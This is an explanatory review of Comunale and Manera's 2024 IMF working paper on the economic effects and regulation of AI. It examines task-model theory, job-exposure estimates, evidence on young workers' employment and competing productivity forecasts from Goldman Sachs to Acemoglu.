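# Comunale and Manera's 2024 IMF Working Paper on the Economic Effects and Regulation of AI

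## What the review is and how it was put together

*The Economic Impacts and the Regulation of AI* is a 69-page survey of research on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects jobs, wages, productivity and growth. It also covers the rules that governments were writing for AI. Mariarosaria Comunale and Andrea Manera are economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors their economies. They published the survey on 22 March 2024 as IMF Working Paper WP/24/65, about sixteen months after the release of ChatGPT made AI a central topic of economic debate.

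An IMF working paper is research in progress, published to attract comments. Every paper in the series carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. Comunale writes mainly on international macroeconomics and previously worked at the Bank of Lithuania. Manera took a doctorate at MIT and worked on automation, including a 2020 article with Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on whether the US tax code favours machines over workers. That collaboration is relevant because Acemoglu and Restrepo developed the version of the economic model on which much of the review relies.

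Comunale and Manera reach three conclusions. First, the economic effects of AI are uncertain. Theory suggests that they will be extensive, but estimates from studies of actual employment and productivity vary widely and do not settle whether the effects are positive or negative. Second, policy and research are partly disconnected, since economists had mostly studied employment and productivity while binding rules mostly dealt with bias, privacy and safety. Third, regulations differ widely between countries because governments face a hard trade-off between limiting the risks of AI and attracting the firms that build it.

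Comunale and Manera state the second conclusion more strongly in the abstract, where they write that regulation has focused "primarily on topics not explored by the academic literature". They qualify this in the body of the paper, noting that the US executive order of October 2023 called for an assessment of AI's effect on the labour market.

### How the authors gathered the evidence

The review is a narrative survey, in which Comunale and Manera chose the works they thought relevant and described them topic by topic. It covers sources up to 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act. They give no list of databases, search terms or inclusion rules, and they neither weight studies by size or quality nor compute a pooled estimate. In a footnote they thank a colleague, Hites Ahir, for a daily newsletter of AI news that was "a key input". A newsletter is a reasonable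 way to follow a fast-moving subject, though it probably favours work that had already attracted attention.

In a systematic review, researchers set the question and the search in advance, screen everything the search returns, and record why they excluded studies, so that someone else could repeat the process. A meta-analysis also combines the results into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. It lets researchers check whether the studies disagree by more than chance would explain, and whether small studies with unremarkable results seem to be missing.

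A narrative survey can summarize a field, explain why its studies disagree and identify gaps, but it cannot establish how likely any value within a range is. For instance, Comunale and Manera report that firms adopting AI saw sales per worker rise by between 0 and 6.8 percent. The two ends come from separate studies of different kinds of firm, and the top figure is for companies that invent AI technologies, not companies that merely use them. The range is therefore not a margin of error, and its midpoint is not a best estimate.

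The missing search protocol matters most for the second conclusion, which is partly a claim that certain research does not exist. Comunale and Manera write that "to our knowledge" economists had produced no empirical work on key economic issues of interest to regulators, and they call for research on market concentration, supply chains and intellectual property. Without a documented search, readers can't judge how thoroughly Comunale and Manera looked for existing work.

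A pooled estimate would probably have been worse than none. Some of the studies report the share of tasks that AI could do, while others report an index that only ranks occupations against each other, and the two can't sensibly be averaged. Comunale and Manera attribute much of the uncertainty to this poor comparability and to a lack of data on individual tasks and sectors.

They also divide the evidence by technology. In the review, machine learning (ML) means systems that predict, recognise patterns or analyse data, which researchers mostly studied before late 2022. Generative AI means systems that produce text or images, such as ChatGPT. They separate the two because data on firms take years to collect, so the firm-level studies available in early 2024 described ML, while the evidence on generative AI came mainly from experiments in particular occupations, such as call-centre work. An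 estimate for thousands of firms using older prediction software and an estimate for one group of workers using a chatbot measure different things, and combining them would give a number that describes neither technology. Theoretical papers often ignore the distinction, and the laws have no common definition of AI.

### The task model

Most of the economic studies in the review use the task model, explicitly or not. Comunale and Manera refer readers to Restrepo's *Automation* (2023), a survey written for the *Annual Review of Economics*, for the details. In the model, making anything requires a set of tasks. Producing a car, for example, requires designing it, buying the parts, welding them and so on. Firms give each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply.

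Automation then means that machines become able to do a task that only people could do before. If the machine is cheaper, the task passes to it, and two things follow. The workers who used to do the task have less work open to them, which lowers demand for their labour (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so output grows, and with it demand for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). In the simplest case, where the affected workers cannot move to other tasks and their number stays the same, the result is a subtraction:

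change in the group's wage ≈ growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost to machines

The full model adds shifts between industries and the movement of workers between tasks. Restrepo shows that a group's real wage falls only if its members cannot easily move to other work and the cost savings from automation are small. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is good enough to replace a worker but not much cheaper.

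The same exposure to AI can either cut or raise pay, as an invented example shows. In an economy with an output of 1,000, clerks earn 500, other workers earn 200 and the owners of machines earn 300. Each task always receives the same share of spending. If AI takes over a tenth of the clerks' tasks and the clerks can't move to other work, their share of output falls from 50 to 45 percent. They then earn more than before only if output grows beyond 1,111, since 45 percent of 1,111 is 500.

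Suppose the machines do the lost tasks 10 percent more cheaply than the clerks did, and firms can buy all the equipment they want at a constant price. Output in the model is then about 1,084, and the clerks earn 488, a loss of 2.4 percent. If the machines are 60 percent cheaper, output reaches about 1,154 and the clerks earn 519, a gain of 3.9 percent. The clerks break even when the saving is about 34 percent. In both cases they fall behind the other workers, whose pay rises by 8 percent with the small saving and 15 percent with the large one.

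This is why so many economists have tried to measure task exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI only replaces people, exposure is a good guide to who will lose ground relative to whom, but not to whether anyone's pay will fall, since the clerks' exposure was 10 percent both times.

The model fits the evidence on earlier machines fairly well. In one study that Restrepo describes, a US industry that went from no robots to 10 per thousand workers raised its value added by 12.5 percent and cut employment by 6.25 percent, while labour's share of its income fell by 5 percentage points. It is less clear whether AI affects work the way robots do. A welding robot takes over the welder's task, but a language model may also make a clerk faster at a task the clerk keeps. Comunale and Manera treat this complementarity as one of the main open questions.

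Weighing displacement against productivity gains also leaves out new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, argue that new labour-intensive tasks offset the effects of automation more than productivity gains do. Exposure measures based on today's tasks can't capture work that nobody does yet.

### What a forecast would need

*The Economic Impacts and the Regulation of AI* (Comunale and Manera, 2024) is a six-page version of the review, published in July 2024 through SUERF, a European network of central bankers, regulators and academics. It extends the economic sources to mid-May 2024 and updates the account of the EU's AI Act to the text published that July. It is also clearer than the longer paper about what is missing, and lists four "ingredients" needed to quantify AI's effects with the task model.

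1. How many tasks firms could profitably hand to AI.
2. How much they would save on each.
3. How far AI could make people more productive in the tasks they keep.
4. How other factors of production, such as capital, would respond.

According to Comunale and Manera, research had not yet addressed the fourth and had only partly covered the other three. Exposure studies count the tasks AI could do, whether or not automating them would be profitable. The longer paper describes one study, by Svanberg and colleagues, that tested profitability, but only for computer vision. For cost savings, economists had the firm-level studies of ML and a few experiments with generative AI. On complementarity, some researchers had sorted occupations into those AI would probably help and those it would probably replace, but most exposure studies did not estimate how large the help would be.

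The fourth quantity can reverse the answer. If the machines in the invented clerks example are still 60 percent cheaper but the total stock of equipment is fixed, firms have to pull machines away from other uses. Output then rises only to about 1,040. The clerks earn 468, a loss of 6.4 percent, where before they had gained 3.9 percent. Average pay across all workers also falls, which cannot happen in Restrepo's model when capital is freely available at a constant price.

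Theorists knew that wages could rise or fall depending on how much capital accumulates, but measurements were lacking. The review describes work by the economist Anton Korinek that shows this effect in theory. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a later working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, provides some evidence on the related question of how complementary investments affect the gains that European firms get from AI.

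Comunale and Manera cite "Hand and Machine Labor", an 1899 study commissioned by the US Congress to assess how mechanisation was affecting work, as a precedent for collecting the missing data on tasks. They suggest that a similar study of AI would record which tasks go into each product in establishments that use different AI technologies.

### How later work has used the review

Researchers have mostly used the review as a reference work. The economics index IDEAS lists 15 works that cite it, on subjects ranging from financial crises and competition policy to the exposure of workers in poorer countries to AI. SSRN, a repository for working papers, reports about 1,400 downloads.

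The closest follow-up also came from the IMF. In April 2025, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) cited the review in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* as a survey of firm-level studies of AI other than generative AI. They summarise those studies as finding "smaller but still significant productivity gains" compared with the experiments. That is a little more confident than the review, whose range begins at zero. Reading the range as productivity is also a problem because, as Restrepo points out, a rise in a firm's sales per worker relative to a competitor paying the same wages shows that the firm now uses more capital or more skilled labour, not that it has become more productive.

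Misch and colleagues also make a forecast from their best estimates of the inputs, following a method that Acemoglu applied to the United States in 2024. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9 percent, weighted by wages) by the share of those that would be profitable to hand over (23 percent, from the computer vision study) and by the saving in total costs (about 15 percent), which gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 percent over ten years. The method leaves out the movement of workers and capital between tasks, on the grounds that its effects are too small to matter when changes in technology are small. That may be a fair approximation for total productivity, but it is much harder to defend for the wages of a particular group, because the clerks' pay depended heavily on how much new equipment firms could get.

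## Estimates of AI's effect on jobs and wages

Most of the review's evidence on jobs consists of exposure measures, which supply the first input to a forecast like Acemoglu's. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, built a measure that several later studies of employment have used. They took a US database of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations and had both people and GPT-4 judge whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse.

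A task counted fully if the chatbot alone could do this, and as half a task if someone would first have to build extra software around the model. On this measure, about 80 percent of US workers have at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent have at least half exposed. The share of workers that human raters put above the halfway mark rises from 3 percent when only the chatbot counts to as much as 49 percent when software and image tools count in full.

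Comunale and Manera word these results differently from Eloundou and colleagues. They write that up to 80 percent of the workforce could have at least 10 percent of their tasks "replaced", and that 19 percent "stand to lose" at least half. Eloundou and colleagues wrote "affected" and "impacted", and defined exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". They also gave "around 80%" as a middle estimate, while Comunale and Manera's "up to" presents it as a ceiling.

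The change of verb matters because the task model treats the two cases differently. An analyst might divide the week equally among ten tasks, five of them exposed to AI. If AI halves the time those five take, a quarter of the week becomes free and the analyst still does all ten. If AI replaces the five tasks, half the job is gone. An exposure score does not show which will happen, or whether the employer will use the free time to produce more or to employ fewer analysts. Comunale and Manera acknowledge in their next paragraph that most exposure studies leave this open. But a reader who quotes only their sentence about Eloundou and colleagues will attribute to that study a forecast of displacement it did not make.

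Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023), whose study Comunale and Manera also describe, tried to separate automation from augmentation. They estimate that 5.5 percent of employment in high-income countries is exposed to automation and 13.4 percent to augmentation. In low-income countries the shares are 0.4 and 10.4 percent. Almost all of the difference in automation probably comes from clerical jobs, which are the most exposed and are more common in rich countries.

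Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023) adjusted an index of AI exposure for complementarity, using each occupation's characteristics to judge whether AI would help its workers or replace them. The adjustment lowers the scores of high-skilled jobs, so exposure looks more even across occupations. It also narrows the gap between the advanced economies in their data (the US and the UK) and the emerging ones (Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa). The adjustment is sensible, but the complementarity scores are themselves judgements about what AI will do in a job, made before anyone could observe it.

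The studies agree more on who is exposed. Eloundou and colleagues grouped jobs into five categories by how much preparation they need. They found that 34.5 percent of workers in the second most demanding category had more than half their tasks exposed, compared with none in the least demanding. An earlier study of computerisation more broadly, by Frey and Osborne (2017), had found the most risk in low-paid work. Greater exposure in more demanding jobs does not necessarily mean that AI will reduce inequality. Webb (2019) estimated that AI could narrow the wage gap between high and low earners by 5 to 10 percent, but the estimate assumes that exposure to AI affects wages in the same way as exposure to robots and software did.

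### Models, forecasts and feasibility

Kogan and colleagues (2023) estimated how exposure to AI affects earnings, using a model built to match what happened to workers after earlier technologies, patented since the 1980s. Technology in the model takes over routine tasks, helps with other tasks, and makes some workers' skills obsolete. In the model, AI lowers the average worker's earnings by 4 percent. Office, production and transport workers lose 6 to 8 percent, while managers, engineers, lawyers and teachers lose around 2 percent. In almost every occupation, the gains from AI's help offset the losses from automated tasks, so the remaining loss comes from obsolete skills.

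The 4 percent average loss depends on Kogan and colleagues' assumption that the workers most exposed to labour-saving technology would lose 10 percent. They also left out the movement of workers between industries, which would probably reduce the losses.

Briggs and Kodnani (2023) at Goldman Sachs estimated that 25 percent of employment in the US and 18 percent worldwide is exposed to AI. Ellingrud and colleagues (2023) at McKinsey predicted that generative AI would automate 8 percent of current US working hours by 2030. They still expected demand for scientists and engineers to grow, because other changes in the economy would outweigh the automation. The World Economic Forum (2023) surveyed 803 companies with more than 11.3 million workers and predicted that 23 percent of jobs would change within five years.

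None of these figures accounts for whether automation would be profitable. For computer vision (systems that interpret images), Svanberg and colleagues (2024) found that 8 percent of US jobs outside farming had at least one task that a business could profitably automate at the costs of the time. Those tasks accounted for 0.4 percent of wages. The result may not carry over to generative AI, because a general chatbot needs far less custom work than an inspection camera.

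| Study | What it counts | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | US workers with at least 10% of tasks exposed | 80% | None |
| Eloundou and colleagues | US workers with at least half of tasks exposed | 19% (3% to 49% on other measures) | None |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | Employment exposed to automation | 5.5% in high-income countries, 0.4% in low-income | None |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | Employment exposed to augmentation | 13.4% in high-income countries, 10.4% in low-income | None |
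| Pizzinelli and colleagues | Index of occupations | No percentage | None |
| Kogan and colleagues | Average earnings | 4% loss | None |
| Goldman Sachs | Employment exposed | 25% in the US, 18% worldwide | None |
| McKinsey (2023) | Hours worked in the US | 8% automated | 2030 |
| World Economic Forum | Jobs that change, for any industry reason | 23% | Five years from 2023 |
| Svanberg and colleagues | US jobs with a vision task worth automating | 8% | Costs of the time |
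| Svanberg and colleagues | US wages paid for those tasks | 0.4% | Costs of the time |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from counting different things. The study of computer vision shows this within a single technology and country. It found that 8 percent of all jobs had a task worth automating. These were 23 percent of the jobs with any exposed task, which implies that about 35 percent of all jobs had an exposed task. The drop from 35 to 8 percent reflects costs, but the further drop to 0.4 percent, a factor of 20, comes only from counting the wages paid for particular tasks instead of jobs. Similarly, the 80 percent of Eloundou and colleagues becomes 19 percent with a higher threshold. Gmyrek and colleagues' 5.5 percent is well below Goldman Sachs's 25 percent, but adding their augmentation share brings the total for rich countries to 18.9 percent.

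Only McKinsey and the World Economic Forum gave dates, and even their forecasts will be hard to check. Checking McKinsey's would require records of the hours people spend on each task. The Forum's covers every kind of industry transformation, so 23 percent of jobs could change with AI playing a small part. A later McKinsey report, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), counts workers rather than hours. It estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need new kinds of jobs over the next decade, but it says the economy could still create more jobs than automation replaces. Employment statistics will at least show whether the occupations it names have shrunk.

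### What firms did before ChatGPT

The review also covers studies of firms that used AI, nearly all of it ML. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) found in US job advertisements from 2010 to 2018 that establishments advertising more ML jobs cut their other vacancies and were quicker to change the skills they asked for, which might mean that ML was replacing workers. Copestake and colleagues (2023) found a similar fall in other vacancies in India between 2010 and 2019, and in the wages offered for them, while jobs that required AI skills paid 13 to 17 percent more.

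Neither result establishes what happened to total employment. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues looked for an aggregate effect and found none, which they attribute to the small number of adopters. If firms with 5 percent of the workforce adopted ML and cut their staff by a tenth, total employment would fall by only 0.5 percent, even if nobody found another job. Normal economic fluctuations would easily hide a drop that small. Job advertisements also record plans to hire rather than actual jobs, and workers whom one firm turns away may find work at a competitor or in another industry.

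Milanez (2023) carried out 100 case studies of firms in eight countries in 2021 and 2022 for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In 23 percent of them, firms reported fewer jobs for the workers affected, who moved to other tasks without a fall in overall employment. The case studies are useful evidence about how managers handle existing staff, but they can't show how many people a firm would have hired without AI, which has turned out to be the more important question.

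The studies of ML may also be a poor guide to generative AI. Babina and colleagues (2024) found that US firms investing in AI came to employ more junior staff and fewer middle managers. In contrast, the literature survey in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes more recent work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at US firms adopting generative AI, mainly because the firms hired fewer juniors.

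### Labour-market data from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026 and sort their occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. They find no sign of economy-wide job losses. But the sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and these may grow faster than others.

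Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Base pay hardly diverged, though the data exclude bonuses and shares.

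Total employment can be healthy despite a gap this large. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so the shortfall is little more than 1 percent of all employment in the data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also have some of the best evidence so far on complementarity. They used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it from those where they mostly work alongside it. Employment growth for the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over. Working alongside AI had no such association, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth. This supports Pizzinelli and colleagues' decision to treat exposure and complementarity separately.

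It is less clear how much of the gap AI caused. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. The adjustment is right if the pandemic left young graduates less well prepared, but it removes part of the effect they want to measure if AI mainly replaces knowledge learned in formal education.

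The timing also raises doubts. Frank and colleagues, in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), trace the deterioration to before late 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and then fell back. They calculate that young workers in the most exposed group have lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed since mid-2020. The first 13 points reversed the boom, and the other 17 came later. The decline continued after interest rates stopped rising.

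Government data show much the same pattern for young workers. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used records that match employers to employees to compare industries within US states. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because employers hired fewer people. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to monetary policy. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used a public household survey and found that fewer young people were moving into highly exposed occupations from outside the workforce, with only a slight effect on total unemployment.

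Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, measured exposure by university subject and tracked graduates' later earnings. In the paper's September version, graduates from the most exposed subjects had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. This can be consistent with the steady pay in the ADP data, because an employer can keep its starting salary unchanged while the people it no longer hires earn less elsewhere.

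The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to monthly government records through December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported the same result for early-career jobs.

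Their design has an advantage over the American studies because they know who adopted AI, rather than inferring it from job titles. But their data stop 18 months earlier than ADP's. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also miss an effect if firms cut hiring because they expect to use AI later. In the US, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* likewise concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak market for young graduates. The decline in entry-level hiring in exposed US occupations looks real, since it appears in several independent data sets. AI plausibly caused a good part of it, but nobody has yet shown how much.

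In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the study's finding that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend of 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that the missing workers were never hired. The 1.5 million gap assumes that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes, so the figure is not an estimate of AI's effect.

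A month earlier, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, had taken a calmer view in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), writing that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market". That claim is defensible for total employment but too broad for people starting office careers. Georgieva also cites IMF research that found employer demand in the Asia-Pacific region fell by about 10 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI.

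### Training and taxes

The remedies in the review mostly assume that AI replaces workers. Comunale and Manera cite OECD advice that employers should provide more training, and not only to workers who are vulnerable now. They also draw on an article by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, which argues that taxing capital too lightly relative to labour makes machines artificially cheap and leads firms to automate too much. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) therefore propose equal tax rates on labour and on equipment and algorithms, and Georgieva now similarly advises that taxes should neither favour nor impede automation excessively. A tax on robots is more contentious. Berg and colleagues (2021) find that it can spread the gains from automation more widely, but that it lowers output in the long run. A later paper by Berg, Comunale and others (2024) finds that education spending is the most efficient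 policy in an economy with robots, ahead of infrastructure spending and corporate tax cuts, but it assumes that robots replace low-skilled workers. The case for education is less straightforward if AI mainly replaces the skills that new graduates have just learned.

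## Estimates of AI's effect on productivity and growth

The size of AI's effect on productivity matters for pay as well as growth, because higher output creates demand for the tasks that workers keep. Economists had studied this effect less than AI's effect on employment when Comunale and Manera wrote their review, so the two also relied on forecasts by banks and consultants.

### Firms that adopted machine learning

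The review's range of 0 to 6.8 percent for sales per worker comes from three studies. Babina and colleagues matched US company data to employees' résumés to see which firms were investing in people with AI skills. Those firms later sold more and employed more people, but Comunale and Manera report that sales per worker did not rise. Czarnitzki and colleagues (2022) found a gain of 4.4 percent in German firms. Alderucci and colleagues (2021) used the text of patents to identify US firms that had invented AI technologies, and estimated that sales per worker rose by 6.8 percent around the time of the invention.

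Gains like these need not add up to gains for the economy. Suppose two firms each have 100 workers and sales of 100. One adopts AI and takes customers from the other, so its sales rise to 107 and the other's fall to 93. The adopter's sales per worker would then be 15 percent higher than its rival's, although their combined sales have not changed. Adopters also tend to be larger and more innovative before they adopt AI, so they might have outperformed other firms without it.

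The best-known forecast, in a Goldman Sachs report by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (which the review cites as Briggs and Kodnani), draws on some of the same studies. The report uses five firm-level studies, with a median effect of 2.6 percentage points (pp), to support its assumption about workers whom AI helps. But Hatzius and colleagues treat the effects as additions to annual growth, while Comunale and Manera describe a rise in the level of sales per worker. A firm that gains an extra 2.6 pp every year for ten years ends up 29 percent ahead, rather than the 2.6 percent it would gain from a one-time rise. The two accounts also differ on the German study, whose effect Hatzius and colleagues put at 2.7 pp.

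### Experiments with generative AI

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, but for narrower kinds of work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found that a generative AI assistant raised call-centre staff's productivity by 14 percent on average. In *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) add that the least experienced workers gained over 30 percent, that customers were happier and that fewer staff left. The assistant seems to have passed on what experienced colleagues knew. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that people given ChatGPT for writing tasks worked faster and wrote better, and that the gap between stronger and weaker writers narrowed.

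Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's assessment when it differed sharply from their own, so it was usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work together. Even an accurate tool may therefore add little to an expert's work, at least until the expert learns when to trust it.

Misch and colleagues list later studies, mostly randomised trials, that found gains from 14 percent for low-skilled taxi drivers to more than 50 percent for software engineers. But researchers tend to run experiments on short tasks with easily judged results, and Acemoglu expects smaller savings where good decisions depend on context. Experiments also measure one step in a longer process. If a programmer writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for the same colleague to review it, the firm may not release software any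 sooner.

### How many firms use AI

In the US, about 18 percent of firms, weighted by employment, used AI in 2018. In the EU, 7.9 percent of firms did in 2021. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the US figure gives large firms more weight, while the EU figure counts all firms equally. The EU figure also excludes finance and firms with fewer than ten employees, and counts a firm as using AI only if it uses at least two AI technologies. Denmark reached 23.9 percent, but 21 of the 27 member states were at or below 10 percent.

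These figures predate ChatGPT, and later ones depend just as much on what researchers count. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), a collection of 14 growth forecasts, includes an OECD study that puts adoption at under 5 percent of US firms in early 2024. The OECD figure counts a small shop and a large bank as one firm each, so it does not mean adoption had fallen since 2018. A European Central Bank (ECB) study in the same collection puts adoption at 75 percent of large euro-area firms, with fewer than a quarter of employees using AI regularly. Regular use by employees is probably the more useful measure for productivity.

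### What the 2023 forecasts measured

Comunale and Manera report three forecasts for the whole economy, two of which their sources present differently. They write that McKinsey expects "the adoption of AI" to add 0.1 to 0.6 pp a year to productivity growth up to 2040. In McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, this is the contribution of generative AI alone. Adding all other automation technologies, which go well beyond AI, raises the range to 0.5 to 3.4 pp. Both ranges also assume that people whose work changes move to other work in which they are at least as productive as they were in 2022, so neither accounts for people who become unemployed or move to less productive work.

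The second, more serious problem is that Comunale and Manera misreport an estimate from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Baily and colleagues expect productivity to grow 33 percent over 20 years without a boost from AI, but Comunale and Manera report this as the amount AI could add. The figure comes from a US Congressional Budget Office projection of about 1.5 percent growth a year.

Baily and colleagues estimate AI's effect separately. They assume that AI makes people in cognitive work 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of the economy. Multiplying the two gives 18 percent, which they spread over ten years in their projection, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. In a second scenario, AI also speeds up innovation and adds another percentage point a year indefinitely. Output then nearly doubles in 20 years, ending roughly 44 percent higher than it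 would have been without AI. They call the numbers illustrative and say elsewhere in the article that the 18 percent might take "a decade or two". Over two decades, it would be only 0.8 percentage points a year.

Comunale and Manera accurately report the Goldman Sachs forecast by Hatzius and colleagues, who estimate that generative AI could raise annual US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years. This would double the recent rate. The forecast assumes that about 7 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and that most of them find slightly less productive jobs, while many other workers become more productive in their current jobs.

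The estimate is often cited but uncertain. It ranges from 0.3 to about 3 pp, depending mainly on the difficulty of the tasks AI can do. The ten years have no fixed start date because they begin when about half of businesses have adopted the technology, which took around 20 years for electric motors and personal computers. Hatzius and colleagues left the result out of the bank's main economic forecasts because they considered it too uncertain. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, which does give dates, puts the boost to US growth at 0.4 pp by 2034.

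### Fifteen percent or 0.7 percent

The widest gap between estimates is in the July 2024 brief, where Comunale and Manera write that private-sector estimates imply a rise in GDP of up to 15 percent over ten years, while Acemoglu "puts the number at just 0.7%". They do not name a source for the 15 percent. It is probably the Goldman Sachs estimate, since 1.5 pp a year over ten years adds up to 15 percent, or about 16 percent with compounding.

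If so, the brief compares two different quantities. The Goldman Sachs figure is for labour productivity, which is output per hour or per worker. It equals the gain in GDP only if people work as much as before. Acemoglu's 0.7 percent is for total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital together. Labour productivity usually rises by more than TFP because firms respond to better technology by buying more equipment. Aghion and Bunel (2024), whose forecast Cunningham includes, use a long-run ratio of about 1.5. That ratio would raise Acemoglu's 0.7 percent to roughly 1 percent and reduce the brief's gap from a factor of 21 to about 14.

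The rest of the gap comes from the inputs. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the method is a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that gives the gain for the whole economy as the share of activity affected times the average saving there:

gain in TFP ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years. He takes 19.9 percent of tasks to be exposed to AI and 23 percent of those to be profitable to automate, so AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks. On those tasks, it saves 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up about 53 percent of all costs, so the total saving is 14.3 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.3 percent gives the estimate of 0.66 percent. In his 2024 draft, the estimate was 0.71 percent because he used a slightly larger saving, and 0.53 percent after allowing for tasks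 that are harder for AI to learn.

The 23 percent share is the weakest input because it comes from the computer vision study. The same study suggests that the share could reach about 80 percent if AI became much cheaper to deploy. Changing only that number raises the result to 2.3 percent, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. Even if firms used AI for every exposed task, the result would be 2.8 percent.

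An estimate near 15 percent requires AI to affect much more of the economy. Baily and colleagues and Acemoglu both use Hulten's theorem, and they assume similar gains where people use AI. But Baily and colleagues apply a 30 percent increase in output per worker to 60 percent of the economy, while Acemoglu applies a 27 percent reduction in labour costs to 4.6 percent of tasks. Most of the disagreement is about how widely firms will use AI, and the experiments provide almost no evidence on that.

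Neither share is convincing. Baily and colleagues don't subtract cognitive work in which AI is unhelpful or too expensive. Acemoglu's calculation holds exposure scores from 2023 fixed for a decade, though AI has already improved a great deal since then. It also leaves out new industries and faster scientific discovery, because Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes. I would be surprised if 0.7 percent turned out to be an upper limit, but it is a useful reminder that a large saving matters little if it applies to few tasks.

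### Later forecasts

Most later estimates fall between the two. Aghion and Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 pp of TFP a year, almost ten times his original estimate. They got 0.8 to 1.3 pp by comparing AI with electricity and the digital boom of the 1990s. For the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimated 0.25 to 0.6 pp of TFP a year in the US, or 0.4 to 0.9 pp of labour productivity. They allow for cheaper inputs passing from one industry to another, and for slower growth if industries with little productivity growth come to make up more of the economy. A 2025 OECD extension gives 0.4 to 1.3 pp of labour productivity for the most exposed rich countries.

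Bergeaud, for the ECB, estimated a gain of 2.9 percent over ten years in the euro area. Arnon (2025), at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, estimated a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 in the US. In October 2026, Georgieva said the gain could be about half a percentage point a year.

| Forecast | Measure | As stated | Pp a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, generative AI | Labour productivity, world | 0.1 to 0.6 pp a year to 2040 | 0.1–0.6 |
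| McKinsey, all automation | Labour productivity, world | 0.5 to 3.4 pp a year to 2040 | 0.5–3.4 |
| Hatzius and colleagues | Labour productivity, US | Just under 1.5 pp a year for ten years after wide adoption | 1.5 |
| Goldman Sachs, dated forecast | GDP, US | 0.4 pp by 2034 | 0.4 |
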